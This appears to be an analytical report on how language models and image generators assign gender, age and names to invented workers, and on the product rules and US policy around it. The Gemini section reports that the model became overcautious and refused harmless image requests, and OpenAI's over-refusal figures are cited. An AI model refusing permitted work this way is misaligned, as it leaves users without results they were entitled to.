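In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the model's majority gender was the opposite of the real one. In 20 of those 27, the model made most workers women in an occupation where most are men. All four models made most chefs women, although women hold 23% of those jobs, and three of the four also made most chemists and doctors women. Gemini 2.5 made 85% of software developers and 78% of engineers women, compared with 20% and 15% in the workforce. Truck drivers, construction workers and electricians remained overwhelmingly male.

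Van der Linden and colleagues report that women were modestly over-represented on average, but their regression for all four models together puts women's share of a typical occupation 6.1 percentage points below their share in the workforce. Separate regressions put it 7 to 11 points above the workforce share in GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral, and below it only in Gemini, the model with the most reversals. The regression estimates are hard to interpret because nearly every occupation is close to 0% or 100% women. A smooth curve fits such data badly, and its value in the middle depends heavily on a few occupations, so the counts of reversals are easier to trust.

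Models from the same developer can also differ. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026), an audit of 10,000 invented people from each of 12 models, reports that GPT-5 nano balanced women and men about as well as GPT-4, while GPT-5 mini had a considerably less even balance. Nurses were 97% women in GPT-4 and 98% in GPT-4o.

Not every test finds a large imbalance. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) reports a difference of only about 2% between women's and men's overall representation across 25 occupations, with more women than men. With the paper's correction method, Claude wrote exactly 12 stories about women and 12 about men for 21 of the 25 occupations. Independent coin tosses would produce an exact tie in only about 16% of occupations. The model probably balanced the genders within each batch of stories, which might also explain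 the small overall difference. It can't do this when every story starts in a fresh conversation, as in Chen and colleagues' test, or when an ordinary user asks for just one story.

### Did developers intend it?

Chen and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning and preference training caused the rise, perhaps because developers wanted to correct an old imbalance. They support this by comparing GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model without such training. Men were 82.0% of the main characters in GPT-2 XL's stories. But GPT-2 XL is also far smaller and was trained on different, older text. Because it was never trained to follow requests, it may continue a request for a story as if it were the start of some other document. Any of these differences could have changed the gender of its characters.

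The successive checkpoints of OLMo 3 provide a better test. Based on them, tuning likely caused part of the rise, but some of it may have come from earlier stages.

In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) found more women in GPT-4o mini's output than in GPT-3.5's. OpenAI had tuned both models to follow instructions, so the presence of tuning alone can't explain the difference. Something in the later model's training must have been different, but OpenAI has not disclosed enough for outsiders to identify it.

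There is some evidence that developers deliberately correct for bias. Mirza and colleagues list the social bias benchmarks that Google, Anthropic and Meta used, and name human feedback among the methods for reducing bias in all three companies' models. Mickel and colleagues suggest that developers may have intervened because newer models differ from older ones, though they could not confirm the cause. They also found words about family more often in descriptions of men than of women, the reverse of the usual stereotype, and suggest that an intervention may have caused this. OpenAI has publicly described rewriting prompts for image generators to change who appears in the images.

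Testing for bias is different from aiming to show more women, and several results look odd if developers planned them. A developer who wanted balance would have added men to nursing as well as women to engineering, but Mickel and colleagues found that jobs already dominated by women became even more female. They conclude that any intervention must have aimed to show more women rather than equal numbers of women and men.

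In the 2024 audit, Mirza and colleagues also asked models for stories about people who had committed six kinds of crime, and told them to mention the offender's gender, age and race. For crimes other than murder, Gemini 1.5 Pro made 96% of the offenders women, although men account for 74% of drunk-driving cases in FBI data. Nobody trying to improve the portrayal of women would want that result, but a crude correction that raised the number of women everywhere could have produced it unintentionally. A single instruction to show more women doesn't explain all the findings, however. GPT-4o, which also wrote about many women executives, made more of its offenders men, and all six models tested in *Neutrality Bites* (2026) rarely made animal heroes female.

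### How narrower output can produce more women

Preference training could unintentionally raise the number of women through accidental differences between preferred and rejected answers. It could also do so by changing how varied the answers are. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) reviews evidence that preference training makes models' answers more alike. One suggested reason is that human judges tend to prefer familiar text, so a model learns to give its most typical answer more often.

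A simple formula shows how this would affect gender. Suppose training changes the odds that a worker is a woman according to

$$\text{odds}_{\text{after}} = k \times \left(\text{odds}_{\text{before}}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

Here $k$ moves all jobs towards women by the same factor, and a $\gamma$ above 1 increases the share of whichever gender is already more common in a job. The table applies each change separately to three invented jobs.

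| Female share before | After a general shift ($k=3$, $\gamma=1$) | After narrowing ($k=1$, $\gamma=3$) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.6% | 0.01% |
| 60% | 81.8% | 77.1% |
| 85% | 94.4% | 99.5% |

The two changes have similar effects on the second and third jobs. They differ most on the first job, which could be carpentry. There, a general shift adds some women, while narrowing removes almost all of them. Released assistants look more like the last column, since the workers they show are nearly all women in some professions and nearly all men in manual trades.

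Narrowing strengthens the existing majority, so it can produce mostly female engineers only if the model already leaned that way. The OLMo 3 base model did lean female in several occupations where most real workers are men. A small shift towards women, followed by narrowing, could explain much of what the audits found, although nobody has fitted a statistical model of this process to the checkpoints.

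### A few favourite names

The narrowing is easiest to see in characters' names. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages and measured how often two randomly chosen characters had the same first name. With ordinary prompts, the names matched 7.3% of the time on average across models, about the rate expected if a model picked evenly from 14 names. The most common names differed between models and languages, and letting a model reason before it answered made no difference.

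Since a name usually brings a gender with it, a few favourites could explain why models give most occupations a single gender.

In *AI Names*, the writer Voss asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to name a character in a novel, repeating the request 100 times for each role. It named the software developer "Marcus Chen" all 100 times. Every plumber got a man's name, often Frank or Mario. It named 66 of the spaceship pilots Kira. When the request said only "the protagonist" and gave no job, 86 of the names were women's, 8 were men's and 6 could be either.

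Claude 3 Opus had written no male software engineers. The two tests show how unstable the figure for a single job can be. The female share can go from 100% to 0% if the most common name for the role changes from a woman's to a man's. Because the tests used different requests, they don't show that Anthropic's models changed how they portray the profession.

Favourite names change between versions. *The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) reports tests in which nine versions of Claude each answered 30 requests for a short biography of an invented expert. "Elena Vasquez" appeared in about two thirds of the answers from Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, and in 6% of those from Sonnet 4.6. "Sarah Chen", which users had complained about earlier, appeared in 0% to 13% of answers, depending on the version. An older favourite, "Elena Rodriguez", had nearly disappeared by the autumn of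 2025.

Brzozowski and Chung see this decline as a sign that Anthropic actively suppresses the names when it releases a new model, but their figures don't establish that. The share for "Elena Vasquez" fell to 6% in Sonnet 4.5, was back at 30% in Opus 4.5 and then fell again. With only 30 answers per version, the share can vary a lot by chance. New training data could also change which name is most common without anyone trying to suppress the old one.

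If developers suppress the names a model uses most, others may take their place. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues gave models a list of banned names, the models soon overused new ones, many of them invented. A method that counted the names already used and chose among several suggestions cut the rate of shared names from 7.3% to 0.4%. The researchers did not measure gender, so it isn't known whether a wider choice of names would also bring more men into some jobs and more women into others.

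Favourite names can explain why one gender dominates a job, but not why that gender is so often female. The favourite isn't always a woman's name, though. In Hamilton and Mimno's stories, which specified no job, the most common name was Elias, in 26.5% of stories, ahead of Mara in 16.7% and Elara in 13.1%. Gemini 2.5 Flash named 93% of its invented experts Aris Thorne, and Aris is usually a man's name. A model may also select a gender first and then a favourite name of that gender, in which case the names would result from the imbalance rather than cause it. Asking for a gender without a name, and then a name without a gender, would help to separate these explanations.

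### Women with "resilience" and men with sports

Mickel and colleagues studied whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B describe women and men differently, which a count of each doesn't show. They first had the models write 100 personas and 100 biographies for each of 63 occupations, without stating a gender. Most of the resulting workers were women, even in most occupations dominated by men, but the share of women hardly rose for plumbers, carpenters, janitors and technicians.

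The researchers then generated more texts until they had at least 100 about women and 100 about men for each occupation and request, which took about 1,000 texts on average. They left out occupations where one gender appeared less than 10% of the time, because generating enough texts would have been too expensive. Within each remaining occupation, they looked for words that were significantly more common in texts about one gender. They compared women and men in the same occupation because otherwise "patient" might look like a women's word only because many of the nurses were women.

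As a reference, they generated texts in which the request did state the worker's gender, and found the distinctive words for those women and men too. They turned each word into a list of numbers, or vector, so that words with related meanings have similar vectors. The similarity of two words, $\cos(a, b)$, is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and it equals 1 when the vectors point the same way. The distance from a set of words $A$ to a set $B$ is

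$$d(A, B) = 1 - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\max_{b \in B}\cos(a, b).$$

This finds the most similar word in $B$ for each word in $A$, and subtracts the average similarity from 1. If $S$ is the set of distinctive words for workers whose gender the model chose, and $F$ and $M$ are the reference sets for women and men, the score is

$$\Delta = d(S, F) - d(S, M).$$

A negative score means that the words are closer to those the model uses when someone asks for a woman.

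When the prompt didn't specify a gender, all three models described women in words closer to the reference words for women, and men in words closer to those for men. The difference was statistically significant in each model. The newer GPT-4o mini showed more women than GPT-3.5, but its descriptions of the two genders also differed more on average.

Mickel and colleagues sorted the words by hand to see what the differences were about. These are the clearest ones:

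| More typical of women | More typical of men |
|---|---|
| Care, empathy and nurturing | Family |
| Appearance | Sports such as basketball and golf |
| Yoga | |
| Mental health and the environment | |
| Excellence, academia and doctorates | |
| Resilience and inspiration | |
| Advocacy and diversity | |

Some of these are familiar stereotypes, but others sound like compliments, and whether those do harm is more debatable. Drawing on work in sociology, Mickel and colleagues argue that calling a woman resilient or inspiring attributes her success to personal strength and hides the barriers that made strength necessary. Similarly, portraying women as the advocates for diversity suggests that fixing an unfair workplace is their job. A reader could reasonably accept the point about advocacy and still think that a doctorate is just a flattering detail.

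The paper's most important claim is that showing more women can spread stereotypes further. Suppose a model describes 40% of female engineers and 10% of male engineers as caring. If 30% of its engineers are women, 19% of all its engineers are described as caring. If the share of women rises to 80%, that figure rises to 34%, even though the model describes each gender as before. Readers who didn't ask for a woman would then see more than twice as many female engineers described as caring.

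The calculation also shows that the total amount of stereotyping may rise or fall, because stereotyped descriptions of men become rarer as men do. If most engineers of both genders are described as caring, the trait may no longer distinguish women from men. The tests identify which words are used at statistically different rates for women and men, but such a difference can be too small for a reader of a single biography to notice. Mickel and colleagues say that their results are no reason to give up on reducing bias. They want developers to check how people are described as well as how many of each group appear, and to disclose any changes they make.

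The OLMo 3 results are broadly similar. When the prompt stated the gender, the tuned models wrote more uniform and somewhat more flattering stories about women.

### Younger women, older men

Age is easier to judge than word choice because it can be compared with official statistics. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) had GPT-4o mini write résumés for 54 occupations in June 2024. Most requests (34,560) included an applicant's name, and the researchers had matched the women's and men's names for popularity, ethnicity and suggested age.

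Applicants with women's names were 1.6 years younger on average than those with men's names in the same occupation. They had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 fewer years of relevant experience. The age gap remained when the model invented the applicants itself and stated their gender, with the men 1.3 years older.

The model then scored the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants tended to score higher, and age helped men more than women. Older men received the highest scores, while young women scored above young men. The extra benefit for men was 0.04 points per year of age, or 1.2 points over 30 years. That difference is small, but it could matter to an employer who ranks hundreds of similar applicants and interviews only the first few.

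Guilbeault and colleagues compare these results with the US Census, which shows no clear age difference between women and men in the workforce as a whole. They had no census figures on age by gender for individual occupations. Part of the age gap in some occupations could be accurate, because women may be younger than men in professions they have entered in large numbers only recently. The researchers also compared online images with census data by industry, and the images showed men as older even in industries where the women were older.

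The link between women and youth probably comes from the training data. In nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, women appeared younger than men on every platform studied. Female celebrities on the film site IMDb were 6.5 years younger than male ones. GPT-2 Large, which has had no instruction tuning, already strongly linked social roles associated with men to older age (a correlation of 0.87). The link therefore predates assistants, and whatever later raised the number of women in stories does not seem to have removed it. According to Stanford University (2025), the researchers criticize companies for relying too much on simple filters instead of dealing with such deeper associations.

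Pay shows a different pattern. Van der Linden and colleagues compared the salaries in their profiles for occupations where a model had produced both women and men. Across the occupations with suitable data, the median pay gap in the United States was $7,592 a year in men's favour. The median gap was zero in three of the four models and $750 in Gemini. The models seem to set salaries by occupation, regardless of gender. People could praise this as equal treatment or criticize it for hiding a real inequality, just as they disagree about the higher share of women.

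### Counterweight or new distortion

People who welcome the higher share of women can point out that the text that models learn from has long shown engineers and executives as men. Portrayals also affect what people believe. Van der Linden and colleagues cite research in which people were less likely to consider a career when they did not see themselves in it, and role models who broke a stereotype increased motivation and confidence. In an experiment with 459 people, Guilbeault and colleagues found that participants who had looked up a picture of a woman in an occupation gave estimates of its workers' age that were 5.46 years lower than the estimates of those who had found a picture of a man. If pictures can spread a false belief about age, stories about women engineers could presumably weaken a false belief about gender.

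The opposing view is that models have replaced one inaccurate picture with another. A model that never writes a male software engineer still links the job to gender. Chen and colleagues warn that readers could come to think of some occupations as women's work when they are not, and Mirza and colleagues argue that efforts to reduce bias often over-represent one group.

The case for showing more women to offset old stereotypes is strongest for engineers, executives and scientists, who were stereotyped as men. It is much weaker for nurses and receptionists, because making almost all of them women repeats the old stereotype and leaves out the men who do these jobs. The change also doesn't help women in the trades, who are rare in the workforce and even rarer in the output. The overall rise in the share of women hides the absence of these men and the shortage of tradeswomen.

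The purpose of the text matters too. If a novelist asks for an engineer and gets a woman, nothing is inaccurate, but designers and companies also use generated people as stand-ins for real customers and workers. A team that used Gemini 2.5's profiles to plan software for developers would be planning as if 85% of developers were women, and a team using them to design safety equipment for electricians might conclude that it needs only men's sizes.

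## Product rules: rewritten prompts, diversity instructions and refusals

Product rules can make an image generator rewrite the user's request, refuse it, or discard the finished picture. OpenAI described all three kinds of rule when it added DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT in October 2023.

### One request through DALL·E 3

The prompt "a portrait of a veterinarian", which OpenAI used to test the system, passes all of the system's checks. ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4 at the time, may refuse requests on sensitive subjects. Classifiers look for breaches of the usage policy, and blocklists catch banned terms.

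ChatGPT then writes a longer prompt for DALL·E 3. OpenAI tuned ChatGPT to add interesting details to vague requests, remove the names of public figures and describe branded objects in generic terms. ChatGPT also gave people specific attributes, such as gender and ethnic background, if the user had given none. The new prompt might ask for a middle-aged South Asian woman in a white coat, examining a puppy. This example is invented, because OpenAI published its veterinarian pictures without the rewritten prompts. If the rewritten prompt adds a gender, GPT-4 has chosen it before DALL·E 3 generates the image.

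More classifiers check the finished picture and can block it. If one of them detects sexual content, the system submits the prompt again with a setting that steers the generator away from such images. OpenAI had noticed that harmless prompts sometimes produced suggestive pictures, especially of women. If an output check blocked more pictures of women than of men, it would lower the share of women, as a corpus filter can. Retrying the prompt may avoid some of that loss. OpenAI doesn't report how often the check blocked pictures of each gender.

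OpenAI added the rule about people's attributes because images from an early trial showed mostly white, young and female people. The company tuned ChatGPT's system prompt so that the rewritten prompts described a wider range of people. It also tried having another language model revise the rewritten prompts. The table shows how well each configuration followed OpenAI's guidelines for rewriting.

| Second rewriting step | Original system prompt | Tuned system prompt |
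|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 64.0 (deployed) |
| GPT-4 | 71.6 | 75.3 |
| GPT-3.5, trained for the task | 71.1 | 77.1 |

The scores combine several tests and are meaningful only relative to each other, so a score of 64.0 doesn't mean that 64% of veterinarians came out as intended. Tuning the system prompt raised the score by 3.2 points, about a fifth of the best configuration's 16.3-point gain. OpenAI chose the simpler version because a second model would have added delay and complexity.

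### How rewriting changes the female share

The effect of rewriting on gender is easy to calculate. Let $f$ be the share of women the generator draws for a job by default. If the rewriter states a gender in a fraction $r$ of requests, chooses a woman with probability $q$, and the generator always obeys, the new share is

$$f' = rq + (1 - r)f.$$

The prompt rewriter makes the worker a woman half the time. The table compares this with a training stage that triples the odds that the worker is a woman in every job.

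| Women by default | Training triples the odds | Half of prompts state a gender | All prompts state a gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25.0% | 30.0% | 50% |
| 50% | 75.0% | 50.0% | 50% |
| 95% | 98.3% | 72.5% | 50% |

This kind of rewriting adds men to nursing as well as women to engineering, whereas instruction tuning generally has not done both. The jobs stay in the same order as long as some prompts remain ungendered, but the gaps between them shrink to $1 - r$ times their original size.

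This assumes that $q$ is the same for every job. In DALL·E 3 a language model chose the gender, and language models can favor different genders for different jobs. If the rewriter made nearly all nurses and most software developers women, the pictures would show the same pattern. A developer could avoid the problem by having ordinary code pick the gender at random and insert it into the prompt.

### What else a rewritten prompt changes

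OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting a prompt can alter its meaning, introduce biases and go against what the user wanted. Early versions of the rewriting added too much detail. For example, they added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles to a scene about tiny potato kings. In another test, adding the word "Japanese" to the description of an elderly man reading a newspaper also changed the park behind him. Describing one person's race can also affect how another person looks. When a prompt described a guitarist as Asian, the violinist beside him tended to look Asian too, though the prompt had not given her race. Describing him as African did not have this effect.

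A prompt rewriter can shift the gender of the workers shown even if it never mentions gender. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) tested how much a single adjective matters. They downloaded six open-weight image generators and ran them on their own computers, so no hidden product rule could interfere. For five hospital jobs, they asked for "a portrait of" the worker, either with no adjective or with "aesthetic", "beautiful", "corporate" or "neutral". They generated 100 pictures for each combination of generator, job and wording, and labelled the gender in all 15,000 by hand.

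These examples show the percentage of men.

| Generator and job | No adjective | "Corporate" | "Beautiful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, surgeon | 17 | 67 | 5 |
| FLUX.1-dev, hospital director | 20 | 41 | 2 |
| HiDream-I1-dev, hospital director | 72 | 25 | 15 |
| SDXL, paramedic | 82 | 72 | 20 |
| Qwen-Image, surgeon | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| All six, nurse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding "beautiful" to a prompt never raised the share of men for any job in any generator, and often lowered it sharply. "Corporate" favoured men mainly in FLUX, although Vandewiele and colleagues conclude that it does so more generally. In HiDream it made most hospital directors women, and in SDXL it slightly lowered men's share in all four jobs other than nursing. A rewriter designed to make vague requests more attractive could therefore increase the number of women by accident, for example by adding "beautiful". All 3,000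 pictures of nurses showed women, so only an explicit instruction is likely to change that.

### Gemini and the limits of a general rule

In early February 2024, Google let its Gemini chatbot use an image generator called Imagen 2 to make pictures of people. It paused the feature about three weeks later. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained on Google's behalf that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users are all over the world and may want that when they ask for football players or a person walking a dog.

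Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, named two failures. The tuning did not allow for requests where showing a range of people was clearly wrong, such as requests for a particular historical setting. Over time, the model also became much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests that it treated as sensitive. Raghavan wrote that users who asked for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog" should have got exactly that. He did not say whether the tuning involved further training, rewritten prompts or both, or how many pictures were wrong.

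A rule that simply adds diversity to pictures of people can suit "a doctor" and fail for a historical figure. An invented doctor can be a woman or a man, but the founders of the United States were particular men, so a picture that shows some of them as women is false. Neither "a doctor" nor "the founding fathers of the United States, signing a document" contains an instruction for or against variety, and the rule will treat them alike.

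A better rule has to account for whether the context already determines the worker's gender. Judging this takes some knowledge of history, and some cases will still be doubtful. A surgeon in a hospital in 1850 was almost certainly a man, but a novelist may want the rare exception. Applying the diversity rule more broadly reduces stereotyped depictions of doctors but produces more historical errors. Refusing difficult requests avoids both problems but leaves the user without a result.

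### Bias measures in OpenAI's later system cards

In March 2025 OpenAI replaced DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT with image generation built into GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares the two systems on prompts that leave gender open, such as "a happy person", "a doctor" or a picture of three construction workers. OpenAI generated 20 results for each prompt and counted how many prompts produced both women and men. It also calculated the Shannon entropy of the results, which for two genders is

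$$H = -f\log_2 f - (1-f)\log_2(1-f).$$

This is 0 if everyone has the same gender and 1 for an even split.

| Measure | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Women, pictures of one person | 14% | 21% |
| Women, pictures of groups | 35% | 44% |
| Prompts that produced both genders, one person | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts that produced both genders, groups | 95% | 100% |
| Entropy, one person | 0.17 | 0.27 |
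| Entropy, groups | 0.82 | 0.95 |

GPT-4o did better on every measure but still drew mostly men, and 54% of prompts gave the same gender all 20 times. If every prompt for one person had produced 21% women, the entropy would have been 0.74, and about 99% of prompts would have produced at least one woman in 20 tries. GPT-4o therefore seems to have given many kinds of people a fixed gender, much as text models do with occupations. OpenAI doesn't break the figures down by job, so they don't show which workers were almost always men.

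The 14% for DALL·E 3 also conflicts with the early trial in 2023, where most people in the images were female. The trial recorded whatever users requested, while the 2025 test used a fixed set of prompts, and OpenAI had changed the rewriting instructions in between. Either difference could have affected the results, so a claim that DALL·E 3 favours one gender is of little use without the prompts that produced the images.

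OpenAI also added a test for the kind of mistake that Gemini had made. The test used prompts such as "The founding fathers", for which OpenAI expected no variation, and measured how often the people in the images matched that expectation. DALL·E 3 scored 92% and GPT-4o 97%. If a user explicitly asks for a historically inaccurate picture, OpenAI wants the model to provide it.

To measure unnecessary refusals, OpenAI tested how often the GPT-4o system complied with requests that its policy allowed. It complied with 99.3% of requests modelled on real use. On a harder set, built from outside testers' attempts to break the rules, it complied with 85.6%, compared with 94.1% when the chat model's own refusals were switched off. These results don't show whether the system refused pictures of some jobs more often than others.

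The card also gives OpenAI's rule for traits that a prompt leaves unstated. The model should fill in missing details to suit the context and show a relevant range of possibilities, without always choosing the most common demographics. OpenAI says that no single balance is correct and that it eventually wants the results to reflect the user's location. For gender, the effect of location would depend on whether the results were matched to a country's whole population or to the people in each occupation there. Women are about half the residents of most countries, but their share of engineers or judges varies a great deal. Google's stated aim of showing "a range of people" doesn't specify which group to match either.

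OpenAI had promised to track its progress with the two measures of variety, but its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April, contains no measure of gender or any other demographic bias. It covers forbidden content instead. Prompts designed to produce such content led to 3,112 images. Of these, 22.0% broke the rules, and the safety checks caught 96.1% of the violations. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), from September, breaks similar results down into nine categories, including hate and politics, and again leaves out demographic bias. OpenAI may still run the older tests privately, but outsiders can't see whether the 21% has changed.

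That gap matters more because Images 2.0, the newer product, has a thinking mode that can search the web and reason about a basic prompt to work out what the picture should contain before drawing it. A language model may again be determining the veterinarian's gender, through a longer process that the user doesn't control.

### Image generators compared

Independent tests cover more systems, though mostly older ones. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, Contreras (2025) gave 13 commercial image generators the same 75 prompts, split evenly among stereotypically male jobs, stereotypically female jobs, and jobs without a strong stereotype. Another AI model judged whether each picture showed a man, and a person who checked 140 of the pictures agreed with 96.4% of its judgments. Contreras works for Aymara, the company behind the test.

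Men appeared in 93.0% of pictures of stereotypically male jobs, 68.3% of pictures of jobs without a strong stereotype and 22.5% of pictures of stereotypically female jobs. In the US workforce, the averages were 81.1%, 49.8% and 17.0%. The generators exaggerated the male majority in stereotypically male jobs. In stereotypically female jobs, men's share was slightly higher in the pictures than in the workforce, but the difference was not statistically significant. Contreras nevertheless writes that the generators under-represented men in these jobs.

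The table shows the percentage of men for six of the 13 generators.

| Generator | Male-stereotyped jobs | No strong stereotype | Female-stereotyped jobs | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | 64.0 | 44.0 | 37.5 | 48.6 |
| Titan v2 (Amazon) | 75.0 | 60.0 | 20.0 | 48.5 |
| Gen-4 (Runway) | 96.0 | 40.0 | 4.0 | 46.7 |
| Imagen 4 (Google) | 96.0 | 44.0 | 16.0 | 52.0 |
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | 96.0 | 88.0 | 16.0 | 66.7 |
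| Recraft V3 (Recraft) | 100.0 | 96.0 | 24.0 | 73.3 |

Although Gen-4 came close to an even split of men and women overall, it was the most stereotyped of the 13 models, with a gap of 92 points between the male and female jobs. Amazon's Nova Canvas had the smallest gap, at 26.5 points. Contreras reports that this gap was not statistically significant, but with about 25 pictures per group and a correction for many comparisons, the test could easily miss a real gap of that size. He suggests that product rules such as rewritten prompts are the most likely reason for the smaller gap. The test can't confirm this, because Amazon's training data could also explain it.

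Titan refused nine prompts, all from the male-stereotyped group and most for authority figures. Men's share in that group was 75%, but it would have been 84% if Titan had drawn men for all nine and 48% if it had drawn only women. Refusals can therefore distort a measurement of bias, particularly if they affect the jobs that matter most.

The hospital study looked at generators without product rules. In five of its six models, men made up at least 92% of surgeons on average across the five wordings. In the sixth, FLUX.1-dev, men made up 23% of surgeons and 9% of paramedics, but 73% of cardiologists. So a model can depart from the usual stereotypes without a diversity rule, and in a way that is hard to predict from one job to the next.

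Newer versions don't always improve evenly across jobs. In Gupta and Brown's figures, men's overall share of the images fell by about 11 points between SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, but nearly all of the fall came from the ten jobs that mostly employ women, such as teaching and social work. Men's share fell from 65.5% to 45.2% for those jobs, but only from about 96.5% to 95.0% for the ten male-dominated jobs. For pilots it rose to 98%, compared with 80% to 88% in the earlier versions.

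Some of these figures may be unreliable, however. In Gupta and Brown's test 40% of SDXL's nurses were men, but in the hospital study none of the model's 500 nurses were. The studies used different prompts, and Gupta and Brown generated smaller pictures and used DeepFace to classify gender. If DeepFace mistook many women for men, their test overstated men's share in the female-dominated jobs, and possibly overall. In another test, where people labelled the pictures, a version of SDXL built for speed also produced only female nurses.

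### Asking for diversity in the prompt

*Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of a diversity instruction directly. The researchers asked five image generators for a chief executive, nurse, software engineer, teacher and athlete. They then repeated each request with added instructions to show one person, avoid stereotypes and "ensure diversity across gender and ethnicity across the batch". People labelled the gender in about ten pictures for each combination.

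Each cell shows the percentage of women without and with the instruction.

| Generator | Chief executive | Nurse | Software engineer | Teacher | Athlete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 70 → 100 | 30 → 29 | 60 → 100 | 70 → 60 | 90 → 71 |
| Imagen 4 | 50 → 90 | 100 → 40 | 0 → 90 | 100 → 100 | 40 → 100 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 56 → 33 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 43 | 90 → 100 | 40 → 22 |
| SDXL Turbo | 0 → 60 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 30 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 100 |
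| Grok-2 Image | 0 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 10 |

With so few pictures, a result of 0% could come from a true share of up to about 31%, and a change from 70% to 60% could easily be chance. Changes from 0% to 90% or 100% are much too large to be chance. Grok-2's executives and engineers went from all male to all female, while its athletes hardly changed. Raza and colleagues call such reversals overcorrection.

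The researchers describe Imagen 4 and SDXL Turbo as the models that diversified most. For gender, whether that is true depends on the measure. The diversity instruction raised the average share of women across the five jobs in every generator, by between 2 points in FLUX and 42 in Grok-2. But the average distance from an even split fell clearly only in SDXL Turbo, from 50 points to 36. It barely changed in FLUX and Grok-2, and it grew from 32 to 38 in Imagen 4 and from 22 to 30 in DALL·E 3. The instruction was much better at adding women than at producing a mix of men and women, and it led only Imagen 4 to produce images of male nurses.

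The wording may explain part of this. The instruction calls for diversity across a batch, but the researchers' sample code requests one picture at a time, so a generator drawing one engineer has no information about the other nine. The most obvious way to comply is to draw an untypical engineer, and if the generator does that every time, all ten will be women. A product that picks the gender before each request, as in the formula above, would avoid this problem.

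DALL·E 3 drew executives mostly as women and nurses mostly as men even without the researchers' diversity instruction. OpenAI may have already been rewriting the prompts under its own diversity rule, to which the researchers then added a second. This is a guess, because they did not report any rewritten prompts. Vandewiele and colleagues tested only open-weight models partly to avoid this uncertainty, since a company can change its hidden instructions at any time without telling users.

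### The US order against "woke AI"

Diversity rules have also become a political issue. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order on the AI models that the US government buys. It gives the example of a major AI model, presumably Gemini, that changed the race or sex of popes, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order describes "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as a threat to reliable AI, and its definition of DEI includes the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs".

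Agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer requests for facts or analysis truthfully and put historical accuracy first. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

It is unclear how the order applies to an invented engineer. The first principle covers a question about how many engineers are women, but someone who requests a story about an engineer isn't asking for a fact. A hidden instruction to vary engineers' gender could violate the second principle, though the same instruction might be acceptable if users could read it. The order sets no standard for whether the share of women among invented engineers should match the workforce or be half. And because the second principle covers only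 what AI developers do intentionally, it may not apply if training unintentionally leads a model to make most software developers women.

The Office of Management and Budget issued the detailed guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, in December 2025. It requires new contracts for language models to address both principles, and it gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. It repeats the neutrality principle but drops the order's phrase "such as DEI". For image generators, agencies should use the guidance, where practicable, to decide which documents to request. National security systems are exempt, although the guidance encourages agencies to apply it to them. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

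At a minimum, agencies must ask a vendor for its usage policy, user guides, a model or system card and a way to report problems. They can also ask for system prompts, details of filters and the results of bias tests. The guidance sets no pass mark for these tests. Hickok (2026), in Lawfare, criticized the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

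The order's stated rationale is that the government should not spend public money on models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology, but should be hesitant to regulate what private customers use. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), a Congressional Black Caucus Foundation brief, describes the order as prohibiting AI models that incorporate or promote concepts such as DEI. That is broader than the order's text, which limits only federal purchases. Companies may still change their products for everyone if they don't want to maintain a separate version for the government.

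To carry out the policy, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, drafted a standard contract clause for AI. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies criticized parts of a revised draft, including its "unbiased AI principles". The GSA issued the clause around the start of October 2026, before formal rulemaking and with some changes that industry groups had requested. It was due to take effect on October 19, according to Robles (2026) in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*. Some commenters on the drafts welcomed the clause but still worried about how it would work in practice, Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’*.

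The Pentagon then issued its own purchasing guidance supporting the two principles, as Harper (2026) reported on October 23 in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. The order therefore remains in force and is beginning to affect contracts.

Even people who support diversity rules could welcome one effect. Agencies can now request much of the information that Mickel and colleagues wanted developers to disclose about what they do to change who appears in a model's output. However, the vendor would be giving it to a government buyer, not necessarily to the public. An agency that wants to know how often ChatGPT's current image generator draws a veterinarian as a woman would have to ask OpenAI for the figure or count the pictures itself.

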